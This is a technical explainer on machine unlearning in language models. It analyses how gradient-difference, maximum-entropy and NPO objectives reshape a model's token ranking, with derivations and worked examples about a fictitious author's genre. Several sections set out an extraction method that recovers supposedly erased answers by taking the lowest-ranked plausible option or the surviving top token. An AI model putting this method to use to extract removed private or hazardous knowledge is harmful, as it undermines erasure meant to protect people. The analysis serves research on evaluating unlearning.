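# Gradient-difference and maximum-entropy unlearning: why a forgotten answer can still be read from the ranking of a model's outputs

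## What the two objectives ask of a model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose chosen data or knowledge without retraining it from scratch. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy law, which in some places gives people a right to have their personal data erased. For large language models, that interest now extends to removing copyrighted text and knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. Retraining on cleaned data would work, but it takes far too much compute to repeat for every request. Most methods therefore fine-tune the existing model briefly, with a two-part loss. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes one part as driving the model away from its old predictions on the unwanted material and the other as keeping its behaviour on the rest stable.

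Two common choices for the first part work on the model's output probabilities. Gradient difference lowers the probability of the right answer, and maximum entropy pushes all possible answers towards equal probability. But the model's output also ranks every possible answer, and someone who can see that ranking may be able to work out what the training was meant to remove.

### Logits, probabilities and ranks

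A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Since these authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning on those answers. One question is what genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. After "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of", the correct next token is "Historical", treated here as a single token for simplicity.

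For each of the $K$ tokens in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit $z_j$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

If a model's vocabulary had only five words, "Historical", "Romance", "Fantasy", "Crime" and "Poetry", with logits of 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.826, 0.112, 0.041, 0.015 and 0.006. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so "Historical" has rank 1 and "Poetry" has rank 5. Greedy decoding always outputs the rank-1 token, so it would print "Historical" every time. Sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so it would print "Romance" about once in nine attempts. Neither method shows an ordinary user much of the lower ranks, but anyone who has the model's weights can see the full ranking.

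Two quantities summarise such a distribution. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$ for the correct token (logarithms here are natural), which makes 0.19 in the example, and ordinary training lowers it. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

$$H(P) = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is 0.63 in the example and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all tokens are equally probable. The loss is then also $\log K$, whichever token is correct. This value, the uniform level, is 1.61 for five tokens and about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000. The loss depends on the probability of the correct token, but swapping the probabilities of "Historical" and "Romance" would leave the entropy unchanged.

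### The objectives in formulas

Both methods need a forget set $D_F$, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set $D_R$, with examples of what it should keep. In TOFU the forget set holds the questions about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the retain set holds those about all the others. Write $L(D,\theta)$ for the average cross-entropy loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on a dataset $D$. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, minimises

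$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta) = -L(D_F,\theta) + L(D_R,\theta)$$

The minus sign turns ordinary training on the forget set into gradient ascent, which raises the loss and so lowers $p$, the probability of the correct token. Many implementations weight one of the terms to balance forgetting against retention, but no weight gives the first term a lower bound. As $p$ approaches zero, $-\log p$ grows without limit, so lowering $p$ further always reduces that term. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) attributes exploding gradients and the collapse of models during unlearning to this missing bound.

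Maximum entropy, or MaxEnt, replaces the first term with a distance from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives each token the probability $1/K$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,U)\big] + L(D_R,\theta)$$

Here $P$ is the model's distribution for the next token, the first term is an average over token positions in the forget set, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another that is zero only when the two are identical. The name of the method follows from a derivation of two lines by Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*:

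$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,U) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{1/K} = \sum_j p_j \log p_j + \log K \sum_j p_j$$

$$= \log K - H(P)$$

Since $\log K$ is constant, minimizing the divergence is equivalent to maximizing the entropy. Reversing the arguments gives $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P)$, which has its minimum at the same place but does not equal $\log K$ minus the entropy. Unlike GradDiff, this term has a lower bound of zero. It depends only on the shape of the distribution, not on which token is correct.

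In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, then used each method to remove the Korean. The loss on Korean text started at 3.47. At the settings they selected, MaxEnt raised it to 12.38, just below the uniform level of about 12.45 for a vocabulary of some 256,000 tokens, while GradDiff raised it to 35.1. A loss of 35.1 corresponds to a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-16}$, several billion times smaller than an equal share. The loss on English changed little, from 4.94 to 5.08 with GradDiff and to 4.99 with MaxEnt. These are average losses, so they don't show where the correct tokens ranked.

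### Where the objectives came from

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) introduced gradient ascent as an unlearning method for language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They negated the training objective on the token sequences to be forgotten, and tested this on models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied gradient ascent to harmful answers, copyrighted text and false statements. They wanted outputs as different as possible from the unwanted ones, and said explicitly that they did not aim to imitate a retrained model.

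Gradient difference, which combines a forget term with a retain term, became a standard baseline through TOFU. Maini and colleagues credit it to *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022). In that paper, Liu and colleagues objected to an earlier proposal that a model should predict as wrongly as possible on removed data, and their objection also applies to the forget term. They argued that if a model would normally do fairly well on a task because it has learned a related one, suspiciously bad performance reveals that someone made it forget.

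The entropy objective appeared a year later in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023), as one of several defences against the extraction of deleted facts. This version maximised entropy in the model's intermediate layers as well as at its output. Yuan and colleagues then turned it into the fine-tuning objective above. They argued that a randomly initialised model contains no information about the forget set and guesses uniformly, so its behaviour is a safe and well-defined target.

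Both objectives are still used, though mostly in altered form or for comparison. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) lists gradient difference among the widely adopted baselines. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) maximises entropy only at the tokens that carry the knowledge, to approximate a model that never acquired it. *BLADE* (2026) stops raising the entropy at a token once it reaches a set share of its maximum, for instance 70%.

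### What the ranking of a model that never knew would look like

Most researchers compare an unlearned model with an oracle model, one trained from the start without the knowledge in question, but neither formula includes this comparison. Liu and colleagues define exact unlearning as a procedure that produces models with the same distribution as retraining on the retained data alone. They also note a weaker version for an adversary who sees only outputs, which is the version relevant to rankings. TOFU uses a substitute that takes less compute, a pretrained model fine-tuned on the retain set only, and *TULIP* (2026) still scores forgetting by comparison with such a model. The comparison can be unreliable, since *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that the score depended heavily on whether it used the original wording of an answer or a paraphrase.

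An oracle model was never trained on facts about Carmen Montenegro, but its answers about her are not random, because it has learned what genres are and perhaps which ones go with which sort of author. Yuan and colleagues found that the answers of TOFU's substitute oracle overlapped considerably in wording with the true answers on the forget set (a ROUGE score of 0.41), although GPT-4o judged 74% of them to be hallucinations. When asked about the parents of one author, who were a civil engineer and an unemployed mother, it described a renowned makeup artist and a research scientist. This answer was of the right kind but incorrect, and such guesses will sometimes be correct.

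So what should the ranking of an oracle model lack? The requirement is that it carry no information about the removed answer beyond what the context already supplies. Let $A$ be the removed answer, $R$ the model's ranking, and $C$ everything the oracle model had to go on, meaning its training data and the question. Then

$$I(A;R \mid C) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The condition holds for an oracle model because nothing in its training depended on $A$ except by way of $C$. It does not hold automatically for an unlearned model, whose weights come from a model that had seen the answer, and in the case of GradDiff from further training steps that used the answer again.

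The five-word vocabulary shows how this differs from low probability and from low rank. Lowering the logit of "Historical" from 5 to −5 and leaving the others unchanged gives the second column below. The last two columns are only plausible numbers. Ranks are in brackets.

| Next token | Before unlearning | Correct token pushed down | Distribution flattened | Oracle model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 0.826 (1) | 0.0002 (5) | 0.204 (1) | 0.25 (2) |
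| Romance | 0.112 (2) | 0.644 (1) | 0.201 (2) | 0.40 (1) |
| Fantasy | 0.041 (3) | 0.237 (2) | 0.200 (3) | 0.20 (3) |
| Crime | 0.015 (4) | 0.087 (3) | 0.198 (4) | 0.10 (4) |
| Poetry | 0.006 (5) | 0.032 (4) | 0.197 (5) | 0.05 (5) |
| Loss on the correct token | 0.19 | 8.44 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| Entropy | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.61 | 1.42 |

Judged by loss, both unlearned models have forgotten more than the oracle model, because both give "Historical" a lower probability than it does. Yet someone who suspects the method can recover the answer from both, by taking the lowest-ranked token from one and the highest-ranked token from the other. One question would prove little, since an oracle model may rank a correct token first or last by chance, so the evidence has to come from a pattern across the whole forget set. If the correct token ranks last for nearly every author, taking the last token extracts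 answers as well as taking the first token did before unlearning.

Early tests of forgetting could not detect when the correct token was at the bottom of a model's ranking. Jang and colleagues counted a text as forgotten when two scores, both computed with greedy decoding, were no higher than their averages on unseen text. One score was the share of positions at which the rank-1 token was the true next token, and the other measured how much of the text the model reproduced from its opening. Such a test cannot distinguish a correct token at rank 2 from one at rank 50,000. It also sets only an upper limit on the scores, so a model passes even if it avoids the correct token far more consistently than it would by chance.

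Probability alone is no better guide. Maini and colleagues point out that an answer can become less probable and still be the most probable output. They also describe the reverse, an "illusion of forgetting", in which greedy decoding starts to give wrong answers although the probability of the right one has not changed. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, the loss on harmful responses had risen to about 60 after some 200 batches of gradient ascent, but the model still answered harmful prompts harmfully. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it output only whitespace. The harmful answers probably persisted because a harmful question has many harmful answers, and the loss covers only the recorded ones.

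A model's output can also have high entropy and still reveal the correct token. If a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives the correct token a probability of 30% and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is about 8.2 nats, or 76% of the maximum. This would satisfy the 70% threshold in *BLADE*, even though the correct token still ranks first.

Even if a model's ranking matched the oracle model's, the model might still retain the forgotten knowledge. Lee and colleagues trained a model that knew Korean to reproduce the outputs of an oracle model that did not, until the divergence between the two was close to zero. They then briefly fine-tuned both models on the forget set, and the imitator regained its Korean much faster than the oracle model acquired it. The same happened with multiplication and division. In the terms of Shankar and colleagues, a clean output shows behavioural suppression,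 while true forgetting would also have to extend to the internal representations, and no method in their survey achieves it. Matching the oracle model's ranking is thus a minimum requirement, and there is reason to suspect that neither objective meets it. GradDiff has no stopping point, so it may push the correct token to the bottom of the ranking, where its position reveals it. MaxEnt aims for an exact tie that training can only approach, so it may leave the correct token slightly above the others, where greedy decoding still finds it.

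## What happens to the ranking when the correct token is pushed down

Whether GradDiff pushes the correct token to the bottom of the ranking depends on how a single training step changes the logits. The simplest case is one prediction whose logits can change independently, as if each were a separate parameter. This case shows the effect of the objective alone. In a real model, all predictions share the same weights, which changes part of the result.

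### One step of gradient ascent

Write $y$ for the correct token. The logarithm of the softmax formula is

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

When we differentiate with respect to a logit $z_j$, the first term contributes 1 if $j$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise, and the second contributes $p_j$:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_j} = \mathbf{1}[j=y] - p_j$$

The forget term of GradDiff is $\log p_y$, and training lowers it by stepping against this gradient. With a step size $\eta$, one step gives

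$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + \eta\,p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

The correct token's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its token's probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the same rule for a classifier in which only the output layer is trained. Their step size also includes the squared length of that layer's input feature vector.

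The update rule never stops lowering the correct token's logit. While the model is still confident of the answer, $1-p_y$ is small and the logit hardly moves. As $p_y$ shrinks, the step grows towards $\eta$ and stays there however improbable the token becomes. Ordinary training, by contrast, slows as it succeeds, because its gradient shrinks as $p_y$ approaches 1. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, make the same observation about a linear classifier, where the gradient on an already unlearned example keeps a constant size and can make the weights diverge at a steady rate. Because no wrong token's logit ever falls, the correct logit must eventually drop below all of them. On the way it passes through every rank, including the one an oracle model would have given it.

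The wrong tokens keep their order. If wrong token $i$ is more probable than wrong token $j$, one step widens the gap between their logits by $\eta(p_i - p_j)$, so $j$ cannot overtake $i$. With the correct token removed, the ranking is the same before and after unlearning, but the probability is more concentrated on the top tokens.

Probabilities behave less simply than logits, because they have to add up to one. For a small step, the probability of a wrong token changes in proportion to

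$$p_j\Big(p_j + p_y - \sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

This is always positive for the runner-up, the most probable wrong token. For the other wrong tokens, it is certain to be positive only while the correct token holds more than half of the probability. Once the correct token falls below half, the less likely ones can lose probability even though their logits are still rising, because the runner-up's logit is rising faster.

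### A worked example with four tokens

This example returns to the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, with a vocabulary of four words. The correct token, "Historical", has a logit of 4, and "Romance", "Fantasy" and "Crime" have logits of 2, 1 and 0. The table applies the rule with a step size of 1. Each cell gives the logit, the probability, and the rank in brackets.

| Next token | Before unlearning | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
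|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 4.00; 0.831 (1) | 2.51; 0.318 (2) | −2.01; 0.0001 (4) |
| Romance | 2.00; 0.112 (2) | 3.08; 0.558 (1) | 7.27; 0.996 (1) |
| Fantasy | 1.00; 0.041 (3) | 1.31; 0.095 (3) | 1.56; 0.003 (2) |
| Crime | 0.00; 0.015 (4) | 0.10; 0.029 (4) | 0.18; 0.001 (3) |
| Loss on the correct token | 0.19 | 1.15 | 9.28 |
| Entropy | 0.60 | 1.01 | 0.03 |

The first step lowers the correct logit by only 0.17, and the tenth lowers it by almost 1. "Historical" loses first place at the fifth step, falls behind "Fantasy" at the seventh and stays last from the eighth onward. By then the loss rises by nearly 2 at every step, because the correct logit drops by about 1 while that of "Romance" rises by about 1.

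At the sixth step the loss is 2.07, well above the uniform level of 1.39 for four tokens, but "Historical" still ranks second. A loss above the uniform level therefore does not prove that the correct token ranks last. However, a token that ranks last must have a loss at or above the uniform level. A token at rank $r$ has $r-1$ others that are at least as probable, so its probability is at most $1/r$ and its loss is at least $\log r$. To rank last among 50,000 tokens, it needs a loss of 10.8 or more. The average loss of 35.1 that Lee and colleagues measured for GradDiff is high enough to allow this, but the average does not determine the loss of any one token.

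Entropy rises and then collapses. After ten steps, the model assigns "Romance" a higher probability than it ever assigned "Historical", so its output doesn't resemble ignorance of the answer. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* that, for a given probability of the correct token, entropy is lowest when a single other token holds all the remaining probability. Gradient ascent moves the model's output towards that distribution.

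### Where the freed probability goes

In the example, the probability of "Historical" falls by 0.831 and that of "Romance", the runner-up, rises by 0.883, with the difference coming from the other two tokens. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for their classifier that a negative gradient on one class lowers its probability and raises that of the most probable other class, whatever the starting distribution. The effect on the remaining classes depends on that distribution. They illustrate this with 50 classes and one large step against a chosen class. When the distribution was nearly flat, the freed probability spread evenly. When they pushed down the most probable class of a peaked distribution, the freed probability went to the few other likely classes and the unlikely ones barely changed. When they pushed down a class that already had a probability of about $10^{-5}$,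 the top class gained sharply and every other class lost probability, including some that had been fairly likely.

A long run of GradDiff goes through the last two of these situations in turn. The correct token starts as the most probable, so the first steps raise the probability of several alternatives. Once the correct token is improbable, further steps only concentrate the distribution. The probability of "Fantasy" rises from 0.041 to 0.095 in the first phase and falls to 0.003 in the second.

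Ren and Sutherland also looked for the effect in language models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour one and disfavour the other, so half of its gradient works like gradient ascent. During training, the responses they tracked, including the favoured one, lost probability. They found that this probability had moved to the model's own top choice at each position. The summed log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same analysis to gradient ascent in general and lists machine unlearning among the common uses of negative gradients, though DPO itself is not unlearning.

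Whether this removes the knowledge depends largely on what the runner-up is. If it had been "Period", as in "period fiction", ten steps would have replaced one correct answer with another. Shankar and colleagues argue that this is hard to avoid with any method based on token prediction, since softmax can only move probability to other tokens, and some of those will mean the same thing. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, raise the same objection and give a formula for it. They assume that the ratios between wrong tokens stay fixed, so the runner-up ends with $p_s/(1-p_y)$, where $p_s$ is its starting probability. In the example this would leave "Romance" at 0.67, "Fantasy" at 0.24 and "Crime" at 0.09. The exact rule widens those ratios, so if anything they understate the problem with synonyms. Their formula fits a loss that lowers only the correct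 token's logit, which is the simplification used in the earlier five-word table. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on several hundred small experiments, reports that a loss allowing only a decrease in the target token's probability sometimes helped.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) measured the effect in unlearning itself. It sampled a range of responses from the original model and grouped them into bands by probability. Responses in the top band were closest in meaning to the target answer. As gradient ascent pushed the target down, the top band at first became more probable. The same happened with negative preference optimization, a gentler variant. After unlearning with that variant, the model's answers were still much closer in meaning to the removed answers than a retrained model's were. Ordinary sampling finds this kind of leak because it is at the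 top of the ranking, and it can occur even when the correct token is at the very bottom.

### Reading the answer from the bottom

Once GradDiff has put the correct token last for nearly every question in the forget set, a reader can recover the answers by taking the lowest-ranked option, as in the five-word table. Further training doesn't fix this worst-ranked token problem, because it lowers the token's probability without changing its rank.

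The forgotten answer is easiest to recover when there are only two options. If a model has unlearned the answer to a yes-or-no question and now answers "no" with high confidence, the correct answer was "yes". With four options, as in the example, the model's first choice rules out only one of them, but the full ranking reveals the answer. Such a model would score below chance on a multiple-choice test.

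Recovering a forgotten answer from the ranking requires the model's scores and a short list of plausible options. Anyone with the weights can compute the scores, but many commercial services return only text, or scores for a handful of top tokens, which hides the bottom of the ranking. The options can come from the question itself, if it is multiple choice, or from general knowledge, since the number of literary genres, for example, is limited. It also helps to know a few of the removed answers already. If an oracle model placed the correct option at random among four, that option would come last in 15 or more of 20 questions about four times in a million. A reader who sees this pattern with known answers can use it to pick the lowest-ranked option when the answer is unknown.

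Without such a list, the correct token is much harder to find. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains fragments of words, pieces of program code and characters from other scripts, and nearly all of them are extremely improbable after "predominantly writes in the genre of". Their logits barely move during unlearning, because each rises only in proportion to its tiny probability. The correct token ranks last only if it falls below all of these junk tokens, and if training ends sooner, it lies somewhere among them. Even in the bottom hundred, it would be one of a hundred candidates. But most of the others wouldn't make sense as an answer, so the reader can discard them by inspection or with another language model. A second model that never saw the forget set would give a better filter, because junk ranks low in both models, while the name of a genre should rank low only in the model trained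 to avoid it. How well these searches work in practice has to be measured with extraction tests.

Longer answers are harder to recover. The reader has to find the first token before asking for the second, and after a wrong early choice, the model is predicting in a context that the unlearning never covered. GradDiff also pushes down words such as "the" and "of" wherever they occur in the answer, so at many positions the lowest-ranked plausible token is correct but uninformative.

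### How far negative preference optimization slows the fall

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) because gradient ascent tends to ruin a model soon after it starts to work. They took the DPO loss and dropped the favoured response, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}$$

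Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model gives to the whole answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant set in advance. The gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $r$ and the weight are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. Once the answer is a hundred times less probable than at the start, the weight is 0.18 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.77 for $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

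For a logistic classifier with nearly orthogonal inputs and more input dimensions than examples to forget, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. The NPO loss also has a lower bound of zero, unlike the forget term of GradDiff.

The NPO loss has a lower bound, but it reaches that bound only when the answer has a probability of zero. Zhang and colleagues write that minimising the loss makes the predicted probability on the forget set "as small as possible". NPO sets no target rank or probability. In the free-logit case, its weight scales every component of the step equally, so the direction doesn't change, and with small steps the logits follow the same path as before, only more slowly. The correct token passes the others in the same order and ends at the same rank.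 With $\beta = 0.5$ and the step size used above, "Historical" is last after 12 steps instead of 8.

The brake acts sooner on longer answers because $r$ compares whole answers. If each token of a 20-token answer becomes ten times less probable, $r$ is $10^{-20}$ and the weight for $\beta = 0.1$ is about 0.02. For a one-token answer, the weight would still be 0.89. Short answers, which are the easiest to read from a ranking, therefore get the least protection. The optimiser may also undo part of the slowing. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales gradients by their recent size, so if the weight shrinks for all examples together, much of the reduction could cancel out. The retain term would prevent this because its gradient doesn't shrink with the weight.

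### Where the free-logit picture stops holding

In a language model the logits are not free. The model turns the text so far into a hidden vector $h$, and the logit of token $j$ is the inner product of $h$ with a vector $w_j$ belonging to that token. If training moves $h$ and leaves the token vectors alone, a step of gradient ascent changes each logit by

$$\Delta z_j = -\eta\,\Big\langle w_j,\; w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k \Big\rangle$$

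If all token vectors were orthogonal and of length one, this would reduce to the earlier rule. But 50,000 token vectors can't all be orthogonal in a space of a few thousand dimensions, and tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. So tokens whose vectors are similar to the correct token's fall with it, and those whose vectors point the other way rise, which can change the order of the wrong tokens.

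Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, worked out the corresponding result for DPO, where the direction that matters is the difference between the vectors of the favoured and disfavoured tokens. They studied likelihood displacement, in which the favoured response becomes less probable even though the loss falls as intended. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the one-token answer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Likelihood displacement also occurred on a larger scale when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. In most of the training pairs both responses were refusals, and the refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

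This complicates the prediction about synonyms. The squeezing effect raises the probability of a likely synonym, while the similarity of its vector to the correct token's lowers it. Ren and Sutherland found that paraphrases of a disfavoured response also lost probability, though more slowly than the response itself. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, the gains came at the beginning of unlearning. It seems plausible that a synonym gains at first and may lose later, but the balance will differ between answers. The correct token probably won't fall to the bottom of the ranking alone. Spelling variants such as "historical" with a small letter could end up beside it or even below it. Always picking the last token would fail if a variant ranked below the correct one, but the variants would help a reader looking for a meaningful cluster among the junk.

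The effect also spreads to other questions because the model uses the same weights to answer them. According to *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, training a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris also made it forget, about 75% as strongly, that the capital of Italy is Rome. It did not make "Paris" less likely as the capital of Italy. Since the training lowered the correct answer to each question, whichever word that was, a low rank can reveal the right answer even to a question outside the forget set.

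The retain term is meant to limit this damage, and in principle it can stop the correct tokens from falling further. GradDiff settles where the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss cancel. If the two sets had nothing in common, the retain term would not affect predictions on the forget set, and the correct tokens would keep falling. If the sets overlap, the retain term does affect those predictions, but where training settles depends on the amount of overlap and the weights given to the two terms, and there is no reason to expect the resulting ranking to match an oracle model's. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows for logistic regression that correlation between the sets can drive the combined training steadily away from the oracle, until the trained model is further from the oracle than the original model was. In *Is Gradient Ascent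 Really Necessary?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of the forget term on TOFU. At every setting, GradDiff moved further from the original model and lost more general ability than training that lowered the loss on both sets.

In practice, the correct token usually stops falling because the developer stops training. Zhang and colleagues followed gradient ascent on TOFU step by step while the model was forgetting two authors. The model most resembled a retrained model at the sixth step, with or without a retain term, and the resemblance then declined steeply. The best stopping point varied from case to case without a visible pattern. We would expect this from the derivation for tokens that pass through a neutral position on their way down.

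Many published runs leave the correct token far from the bottom of the ranking. Zhai and colleagues measure exact memorization, which is how often the model ranks the answer's true next token first. For Llama-2-7B on TOFU, the score was 0.999 before unlearning, 0.92 after gradient ascent and 0.64 after GradDiff, compared with 0.67 for a retrained model. Koh and colleagues found that answer tokens were at least about as probable after gradient ascent or NPO as in a retrained model. But averages like these can hide large differences between tokens. The retrained model scores so high because much of an answer repeats the question or follows from grammar, and the score doesn't show where the remaining third of the tokens rank.

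The derivation gives a reason to expect such differences. Since the step is proportional to $1-p_y$, the answers that a model knows best move most slowly. With two tokens and a step size of 1, a correct token that starts at a probability of 0.9 loses first place after six steps, while one that starts at 0.999 takes about 500. Shared weights will reduce these differences somewhat, because progress on one answer carries over to others. Still, a single run can leave some answers at rank 1 and push others to the bottom, so a reader who doesn't know where a given answer ended up has to check both ends of the ranking.

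## What happens to the ranking when the distribution is flattened

Unless MaxEnt makes the distribution perfectly uniform, the tokens still have a ranking. Even the randomly initialised model that Yuan and colleagues took as their ideal is not exactly uniform, but its logits differ slightly by chance, so their order carries no information about the removed answer. A flattened model can have the same entropy, but its small remaining differences come from a model that knew the answer. How each training step changes the logits determines whether the correct token still ranks first.

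### The gradients of two flattening losses

As with GradDiff, the simplest case is a single prediction whose logits can change independently. The derivative of a softmax probability is $\partial p_k/\partial z_j = p_k(\mathbf{1}[k=j]-p_j)$, and applying it to the entropy gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -\sum_k (\log p_k + 1)\,p_k\,(\mathbf{1}[k=j]-p_j) = -p_j\,(\log p_j + H)$$

The contributions of the "+1" cancel because the probabilities add up to one. MaxEnt minimises $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,U)$, which equals $\log K - H$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

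$$z_j \leftarrow z_j - \eta\,p_j\,(\log p_j + H)$$

A logit falls if its token's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and rises if it is below. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, the entropy $H$ is 0.60 and the threshold $e^{-H}$ is 0.55, so at first only the logit for "Historical" falls.

The reversed divergence has a simpler gradient:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \frac{1}{K}$$

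This is equivalent to ordinary training with the uniform distribution as the target instead of a single correct token. The literature uses names inconsistently, and *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* describes this version as entropy maximisation too. Below, "entropy loss" means $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,U)$ and "uniform-target loss" means $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P)$. Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, derive both gradients for any fixed target distribution, and the formulas above are the special case where the target is uniform.

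*Get Confused Cautiously* (Zhang, Liu and Patras, 2024) argues that the entropy loss makes training more stable. Its derivative contains the factor $\log p + 1$, while the derivative of the uniform-target loss contains $1/p$, which becomes very large for improbable tokens. But the softmax derivative contains a $p$ that cancels the $1/p$, so the logit gradient derived in the paper is bounded. It is $K$ times $p_j - 1/K$ only because the paper sums the loss over the vocabulary, while the formula above averages it.

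How the two losses treat improbable tokens matters more for the ranking. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a distribution with an entropy of $H = 1$, the uniform-target loss raises the logit of a token with probability $10^{-9}$ about a thousand times faster than the entropy loss does, because the entropy gradient contains the token's probability as a factor. The entropy loss therefore evens out the likely tokens first, while the improbable ones stay far below them. Among tokens with probabilities below $e^{-(1+H)}$, it even widens the logit gaps for a while, since the more probable of two such tokens rises faster.

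### Why the original order survives on free logits

The following argument is a derivation from these formulas, not a published result about unlearning. It applies to both losses.

Neither loss depends on which token is which, so swapping the logits of "Historical" and "Romance" leaves both losses unchanged. If the two logits are equal, swapping them changes nothing, so the gradient must be the same for both. A training step then moves them by the same amount, and they stay equal. *Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same swap to prove more generally that a function which treats all its inputs alike gives equal outputs for equal inputs.

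Next, suppose that training is continuous, so that the logits follow the equation

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Both losses are smooth, so exactly one path runs through any given point, forwards and backwards in time. Suppose "Historical" starts above "Romance" and the two tie at some time $T$. If we follow the equation backwards from the tie, the logits stay equal, because the gradient never separates equal logits. No other path runs through the tie, so the two must have been equal from the start, which contradicts the assumption. They therefore never tie at any finite time. The logits change continuously, so neither can overtake the other without a tie. The original order lasts throughout training, and the tokens become equal only in the limit.

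The same holds for probabilities, since softmax produces ties only where two logits are equal, as *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026) notes.

The closest published theorem concerns a different model, a simplified version of the attention head, which is the component of a language model that decides how much weight each earlier token gets. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) prove that the attention weights keep their order under continuous training, which they call a no-crossing property. In their model the weights move apart until one token has all the weight, whereas flattening brings them together, so the order can stay the same in either case. They note that continuous training leaves out discrete steps, adaptive step sizes and randomness.

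For the uniform-target loss, the result extends to ordinary training in steps. The loss is convex in the logits as well as symmetric. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) includes a proof that the gradient of such a function has the same order as its inputs. The larger of two logits thus gets the larger downward push, and the gap between them can only shrink. The remaining danger is that a step is so large that it carries the upper logit past the lower one. Let $d = z_i - z_j$ be a positive gap. One step changes it to

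$$d' = d - \eta\,(p_i - p_j)$$

Since $p_i + p_j$ is at most 1,

$$p_i - p_j \;\le\; \frac{p_i-p_j}{p_i+p_j} = \tanh\frac{d}{2} \;<\; \frac{d}{2}$$

So $d'$ is greater than $d(1-\eta/2)$, and every step of size 2 or less preserves the order. With a vocabulary of two tokens this limit is exact, because any larger step makes two nearly tied tokens swap places. In a large vocabulary that is already nearly flat, much larger steps also preserve the order.

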